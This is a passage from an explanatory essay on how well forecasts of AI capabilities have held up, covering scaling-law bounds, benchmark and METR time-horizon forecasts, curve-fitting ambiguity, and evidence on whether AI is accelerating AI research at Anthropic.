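*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returns to compute as the predictor but estimates an upper limit on scores instead of a single forecast. For each of six benchmarks, the limit is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed. The compute figure covers only the main training run, but the scores come from models after post-training, the further training that developers use to make a model follow instructions or reason better.

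Zhang and colleagues divided thousands of open models into four periods ending in March 2025 and tested each period's boundary on the next period's models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models inside the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where more of the newer models exceeded the old boundary than expected. They then tested 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026. The boundaries mostly held again, and mathematics was still the main exception.

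This is useful for a developer planning a budget, but it is weak evidence that anyone can foresee a jump. Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they did not check whether it would hold for larger runs. Accounting for compute also helped less than one might expect. A boundary that ignored compute missed its target share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped boundary.

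Counting how many models cross a boundary is also a poor way to detect a jump. If developers released 500 models in a period, about ten should exceed the boundary. One extra model far above all the others would raise the share exceeding it by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that accounts for the size of each miss, but it averages over all the models, so a single extraordinary one has little effect.

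Models can get much better at maths without getting larger. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters on a set of hard maths problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the gain is because newer models of the same size have often trained on more data. But the maths boundary also rose at fixed compute, mostly among the models with the most compute. A scaling law whose only input is compute can't predict gains from a better training method.

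## How have forecasts from benchmark trends turned out?

A forecaster who extends a benchmark trend over time only has to assume that gains will continue at about the same rate, without knowing whether they came from more compute or better training. Several groups have published dated forecasts of this kind, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### A backtested forecast for January 2026

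In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks at the start of 2026. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and work through a task in many steps.

They began by backtesting six methods, each of which started from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from that input, and others first predicted a measure of general ability. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, PC-1, combined a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number.

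Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next, as in economists' simulated out-of-sample tests. They counted errors only on models that had set a new record. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From compute |
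|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

They chose the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because those data are public for nearly all leading models. It has two steps:

Elo = c · date + d
score = σ(e · Elo + f)

σ is the S-shaped curve from the last section, and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

The backtest weakly supported a forecast 11 months ahead, since some of its test periods lasted only two months. It also used benchmarks of questions and short problems, while the forecast was about agents doing long tasks.

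Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One was for agents with a few simple tools, and the other was for the best published results, which usually come from developers who have tuned an agent to the benchmark. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with simple tools and 62% in the best published set-up.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome |
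|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, simple tools | 54% | About 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, best result | 87% | About 81% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges), simple tools | 55% | No close equivalent |
| Cybench, best result | 66% | About 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No close equivalent |

All the outcomes are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic reported the 81% and 82% scores, and the benchmark's maintainers got the 74% by running a minimal agent. The RE-Bench forecast is hard to score because METR made the benchmark's tasks part of a larger test suite, and developers seldom report results on the original scale.

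Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best SWE-Bench result well. Their forecast was 6 points too high, while assuming no change from 62% would have been 19 points too low. Their other two forecasts with known outcomes were 16 and 20 points too low. They forecast 54% for simple agents and 87% for tuned ones, so the two figures are not a range for a single result. The gap between simple and tuned agents turned out to be about 7 points, rather than the 33 they expected.

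The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because almost all the models in their data came from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

The forecasts gave ranges for dates instead of scores. The best guess for when a model would score 90% on SWE-Bench was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. For a model matching the experts on RE-Bench, the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that a correct result would hardly be evidence for the method.

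A more confident forecast for the same benchmark did worse. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. One reader in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario needed a SWE-Bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August, so progress was about half as fast as expected.

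### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmarks like SWE-Bench soon saturate, but METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, because people can always write longer tasks. The organisation introduced it in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and describes the current method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. METR averages the times of the successful attempts to get the task's length, and estimates the length of tasks it has no reliable times for.
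2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

The curve has the form

chance of success = σ(β · log₂(h/t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.56, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

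This chance is an average over different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

### Exponential growth at the wrong rate

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, it expected AI systems to be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend continued. Growth has since been faster. METR's January 2026 revision (METR, 2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months.

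The difference compounds quickly. This is what happens to a one-hour horizon at each rate:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 4.3 months | 7 hours | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 hours | 102 hours |

After two years, the fastest rate gives a horizon more than nine times as long as the slowest.

In the first year, horizons grew faster than the seven-month trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The seven-month trend would have given 3.3 hours, which is below that range.

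Whether this counts as a success depends on what someone wanted to know. Anyone who asked in early 2025 whether progress would level off or keep growing exponentially would have got the right answer from the trend. But many people wanted a date. A one-hour horizon in February 2025 reaches a 40-hour working week in March 2028 if it doubles every seven months, but in September 2026 if it doubles every 3.6 months. For a company deciding when to have safety measures ready, a forecast date that is 18 months too late is a failure, even if the forecast was right that growth would be exponential.

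In its March 2025 post, METR noted that using only the data from 2024 and 2025 would bring the forecast for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. The evidence available then didn't settle which period to extrapolate from, and the longer record turned out to give the less accurate forecast.

METR also later revised the data. In January 2026 it increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the horizon for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023.

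A forecaster who backtests on METR's revised figures today is extending a steeper trend than anyone could have seen in 2025. Testing a trading rule on Enron's corrected earnings has the same problem, although METR's revision was much smaller.

### How solid is the trend?

People had timed only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

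A factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by only about four months, because it equals 1.2 doublings at the latest rate. An error in the doubling time matters far more over several years. ErnestScribbler also describes a bias that could affect the doubling time and can't be detected from METR's published data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should.

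Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a deeper problem: multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI. In results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

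If models reach a range of task lengths where difficulty rises faster or slower with length than before, the doubling time could change even though the underlying rate of progress hasn't. A backtest that covers only shorter tasks can't be used to find those ranges.

### Adjusting the trend by judgement

Forecasters who know about these problems often start from the trend and adjust it. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

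Five months later, a more cautious forecast went wrong in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

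Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. Her original median required the horizon to double about every six months after the release of Opus 4.5, and her new guess required it to double about every three.

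The 12-hour estimate alone could hardly justify such a large change. The bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, was the same as METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement was compatible with no progress. Cotra also relied on evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

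Her first forecast is hard to score. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish her median from her 80th percentile. Cotra also doubts that the measure means much for projects lasting several weeks, because a team can usually divide them into shorter tasks. The best available indication is an estimate by the writer Ramez Naam, who inferred time horizons from an index of many benchmarks. He put the longest 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. The 50% horizon must be longer than that, so it had probably passed her median four months before the forecast's end date.

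One result above a forecaster's 80th percentile is not strong evidence against the forecaster, since results should land there one time in five. But the title of Cotra's post suggests a longer pattern.

### An outcome with a probability under 4%

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate model, which simulates how AI will speed up AI research and takes time horizons as one input. The team publishes new forecasts every few months, and they have moved a good deal. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. The automated coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

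In August 2026, the team used the model to forecast how much AI would be speeding up AI progress by November. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times below 4%. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) put the speed-up at about 1.7 times. If that is right, the result would favour a rival model that had given a speed-up that large a 40% chance, by a likelihood ratio of at least 10 to 1.

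The size of the model's miss is uncertain, however, because nobody observed the speed-up directly. Lifland and colleagues inferred it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in that report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the overall speed-up was 1.3 times and AI's share was still 80%, AI alone would have sped up progress by only about 1.2 times.

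Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. The term means, roughly, that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later.

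The filtered model now fits November 2026 perfectly, but only because its builders selected the runs that did, which makes it a retrofitted backtest. The new dates also depend on runs that had looked very unlikely in August. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons for the miss but say they could not reach strong conclusions about which is right. They don't rely on the filtered model alone, and several simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

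### Superforecasters and experts

People who forecast mainly by judgement have also made predictions about AI for specific dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute later compared their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

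| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster AI progress in general would have made all four more likely, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament's short-term questions on all subjects.

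An earlier forecast missed by more. In 2021, professional forecasters working for the statistician Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

Superforecasters usually do well by staying close to base rates and expecting less change than the news suggests. That habit seems to have hurt them here, but it would have helped in the summer of 2025, when both *AI 2027* and the arguments that ryan_greenblatt had found compelling turned out too aggressive. A correction such as "always expect more than the forecasters do" would therefore have failed less than a year after it seemed obvious.

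Most of the forecasts for 2026 that missed were too low. Those errors may all have one cause, faster progress on coding tasks, so they count as few independent cases.

### Benchmark horizons and company work

Even an accurate benchmark forecast may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the horizon he derived from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For the leading models on 1 September, benchmarks implied the 26.7 hours mentioned above, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

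Other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November update, and its staff judged none of them useful. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

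METR would accept much of this, since it says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that horizons probably differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. It also measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project. An employee who already knows the code might finish the same task much faster, so part of Naam's gap comes from differences in how well the people being timed knew the code.

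The choice of 80% also matters because impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has GPT-5's curve, but 10% of the tasks at a company are impossible for it at any length, perhaps because the request leaves out something essential. Its 50% horizon falls from 137 minutes to 104, while its 80% horizon falls from 25 minutes to 11. If 19% of the tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon is still over an hour, but the 80% horizon is under a minute. If 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however good it is at everything else. Critics have raised an objection about impossible tasks with Naam, and a small share of such tasks could produce a very large gap.

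OpenAI's figures are less discouraging at lower reliability. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents there complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, although they fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours for the research tasks. That is far longer than 12 minutes, but still less than a tenth of the benchmark's 50% horizon, which must be above 26.7 hours.

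For forecasting dates, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the same abilities should appear in company work about 18 months after they appear on the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If so, horizons in real work follow a slower trend, and forecasters would have to measure it directly instead of adding a fixed delay to METR's trend. Four months is barely one doubling on the benchmark, so the OpenAI data can't yet show whether the gap is constant or widening.

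## Can the data tell a jump from a faster trend?

AI progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasters expected. The trend may have become steeper once, or it may be getting steeper all the time. A single large improvement may also have raised the scores before progress went back to its old rate. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028, but a few noisy measurements can fit all of them.

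### Five curves through five points

Suppose five models released six months apart have time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A forecaster could draw at least five curves through these points:

1. An exponential: the horizon doubles every 6 months.
2. A faster-than-exponential curve: the first doubling takes 7 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.
3. An S-curve: growth is almost exponential at first but levels off at 100 hours.
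4. A break: the doubling time is 6.7 months until month 12 and 5.3 months from then on.
5. A step: the horizon doubles every 6.9 months throughout, but an extra improvement between months 12 and 18 raises it by 30% once.

The table gives the horizon in hours on each curve.

| Curve | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64 | 256 |
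| Faster than exponential | 1.10 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 127 | 2,230 |
| S-curve | 0.95 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 43 | 77 |
| Break | 1.05 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 84 | 403 |
| Step | 1.08 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 15.6 | 52 | 174 |

Every curve comes within 10% of all five measurements, but their forecasts for month 48 range from about two working weeks to more than a working year.

One more model wouldn't show which curve is right. In month 30, the S-curve gives 27 hours and the faster-than-exponential curve gives 44. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, would include both. Akaike's penalty, described earlier, would favour the exponential because it has the fewest adjustable numbers. But the penalty is a precaution against overfitting and gives little reason to be confident that growth will stay exponential for another two years.

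### The curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project included a faster-than-exponential curve of this kind in the model behind *AI 2027*. The blogger titotal criticized it in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first one, so the horizon in the example above becomes infinite in month 70.

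One of titotal's complaints was that the starting point then hardly matters. Starting the example at a horizon of one second instead of one hour would delay the 2,000-hour horizon by only about 16 months on the faster-than-exponential curve, compared with about six years on the exponential. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and little on the measurements. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly when extended backwards, and that very different curves could fit them.

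Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms, and the team revised its model. But he defended the curve mainly on grounds other than its fit to past data. Todd similarly argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an AI system that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks lasting several weeks should also manage tasks lasting several months. A system that could do everything people can do, at any length, would have no finite horizon.

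This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not by any particular date. The early evidence suggested that the AI 2027 team had placed the bend too early. In tdo's discussion thread, one reader pointed out that the team's faster-than-exponential line showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and no model released that year came close to four hours. But anyone who went back to an exponential with a seven-month doubling time would have underestimated progress in 2026.

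### Testing the shapes on METR's data

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four plausible curves fitted to METR's real results. The curves predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, and their probabilities were almost equally well calibrated. Their forecasts differed greatly even though they were similar over the past data.

A jump is hard to tell from a faster trend partly because each horizon estimate is uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The date of a break is uncertain too. In the discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one reader thought an analyst could safely move the breakpoint as late as mid-2024 if other knowledge about AI development made that more sensible. That may well be reasonable,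 but it adds another choice that analysts can make after seeing the data.

The definition of the horizon also affects the shape of its trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining it as the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. A model more reliable than people at every task length would have an infinite horizon under this definition. If AI systems ever reach that point, this horizon must grow faster than exponentially on the way there, whatever happens to the 50% horizon.

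### How Epoch AI looks for acceleration

Another way to reduce the noise is to combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the S-shaped curve from earlier sections. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

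They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. They also found that a model's capability predicted its time horizon fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

A rise of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months. A straight line in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and a bend in one trend should appear in the other.

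Epoch AI checks for a bend in the trend by fitting several curves and comparing how well each predicts held-out data. Three of the four measures it tested, including the index and METR's horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

The size of the acceleration is less certain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the index starts rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's horizons start growing 40% faster in October 2024. If Ho and colleagues' conversion were exact, both measures would have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. Both dates roughly coincide with the first reasoning models, so it seems likely that something changed in 2024. But a forecaster extending the trend has to choose between two different slopes.

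### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is a current example of the same problem. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company reviewing internal data and interviewing employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

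Other versions of the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Outsiders can't easily check which is right. Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and shares few scores with the public index, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics.

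The main alternative to a faster trend is a one-time jump. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so strong that *Over eight months of progress in two* examined whether it was a temporary boost or the start of faster progress. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the old trend. This looks more like one exceptional model than a general speed-up.

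An analyst who fits two connected lines can easily mistake a jump for a faster trend. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, apart from a single extra gain of 6 points when a new model is released. She keeps the line fitted to earlier models fixed, starts a second line from its end just before the jump, and adds a new model's score every three months. After a year, the second line rises by 23 points a year, making progress look 1.5 times as fast even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. The apparent acceleration falls to 1.3 times after two years and 1.2 after three. A real change in the rate would not fade like this, but METR had only a year of data after October 2025.

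METR had scores from unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of improvement afterwards. He argues that the internal models' scores rule this out because they kept rising quickly. Adding those scores raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier reports.

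METR was also confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. This makes it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to bigger training runs, but it doesn't rule out a jump. A company can train one unusually large model without changing how fast its compute grows over several years.

### Redrawing the graph

A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. With a jump at Mythos Preview and the smaller Sonnet models left out, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay started the steeper trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the new model.

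Leaving out the Mythos models as well gave a trend of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both trends continued, the weaker models would eventually overtake the Mythos models, so at least one trend has to change. dprkay thinks the weaker models may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's output.

The redrawings do not refute METR. dprkay thinks progress is now about twice as fast as before but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026, and acknowledges that the apparent pattern may just be noise.

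A one-year forecast changes little whether progress is 1.63 or 1.9 times as fast as before. Progress that takes 12 months at 1.9 times the old rate takes 14 months at 1.63 times. If Mythos had been only a jump and the old rate returned, the same progress would take 23 months. The difference between 1.63 and 1.9 matters more for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold at double the baseline rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

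The threshold also requires that AI could plausibly account for much of the speed-up. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This is some evidence that AI meets the requirement, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

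nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's similar speed-up came in late 2025 and is visible in the public index. The best models in the industry have not sped up twice and reached four times the original rate. Instead, each company has sped up once. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training, only later.

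If that is right, the speed-up is real but may be a one-time change in the rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development. A year of scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, so evidence from inside the company is especially valuable.

Most of that evidence is secret. Anthropic told METR that it redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra, who works at METR but has not seen the full report, the redactions include its reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher who favours a redacted explanation other than AI, so the redactions also cover at least one opposing view. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR took no payment from Anthropic and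 was free to publish its main conclusions.

### When the measuring scale changes

Revising a test can make steady progress look like a speedup. Costa compared the time horizons of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who used old scores for early models and new scores for later ones would therefore see progress speed up by about a fifth, even if the true rate hadn't changed. Seven models are too few for a precise comparison, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

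His audit found only seven systems with both compute and time-horizon data. It also shows how much forecasters rely on one organisation. Of the 71 numerical results in his sample, 52, or 73.2%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the sample is equivalent to one with fewer than two equally represented sources. None of the closed models from 2026 in his sample had a public estimate of training compute, so outsiders can't use them to check METR's claim about compute at Anthropic.

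Any claim that progress has accelerated has a deeper problem, because nobody has a scale on which equal steps are known to be equal gains in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. That one update added more hours than all previous progress in AI combined, but it was also just 1.3 doublings in a long series. Neither hours nor doublings are obviously the right unit for ability in general.

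The Epoch index has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues' formula sets the size of each step on the scale by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch some parts of the scale. Critics add that many new reasoning benchmarks arrived in 2024, just as reasoning models did. The new tests may separate those models more sharply than older tests would have, which could explain part of that year's acceleration. METR's test also joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and this change in tasks may explain part of the bend in its trend.

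A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line, but only an uneven scale can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found little change in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a steadily improving model will cross that range quickly and its time horizon will seem to jump. They warn that difficulty could also stay flat in places, or rise unusually steeply, among tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

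One check would be to compare when different companies' scores start rising faster. If a quirk of the scale caused the jump, this should happen at the same score for every company. If a new training method caused it, this should happen when each company adopts the method, whatever its models' scores at the time.

### What holds up under reanalysis

These problems do not make the whole trend doubtful. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Allowing for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but raising them all by a similar percentage moves the trend line up without making it much steeper. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the range around each horizon by 14%.

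Changing the formula makes little difference either. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's S-shaped curve is only one of many that give exponential growth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) corrects a mistake in how the curves had been fitted. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without using release dates, so their method can't build a trend into the results. After they rescaled the results for comparison, their graph was almost the same as METR's.

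So there is strong evidence for rapid, roughly exponential growth on these tasks, but much weaker evidence for any particular kind of acceleration. All these reanalyses use METR's own tasks, so they can't show whether another set of long tasks would give the same trend.

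## How reliable are forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

METR's time horizons mostly measure general skill at computer work. Companies and governments also want to know when a model will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon, but they have much less evidence for forecasting this.

### Why dangerous capabilities are harder to forecast

A company's models cross a given threshold only once. A forecaster who follows five companies and two thresholds can therefore learn from at most ten crossings. Rival companies often make similar advances within months of each other, so the number of independent cases is even smaller.

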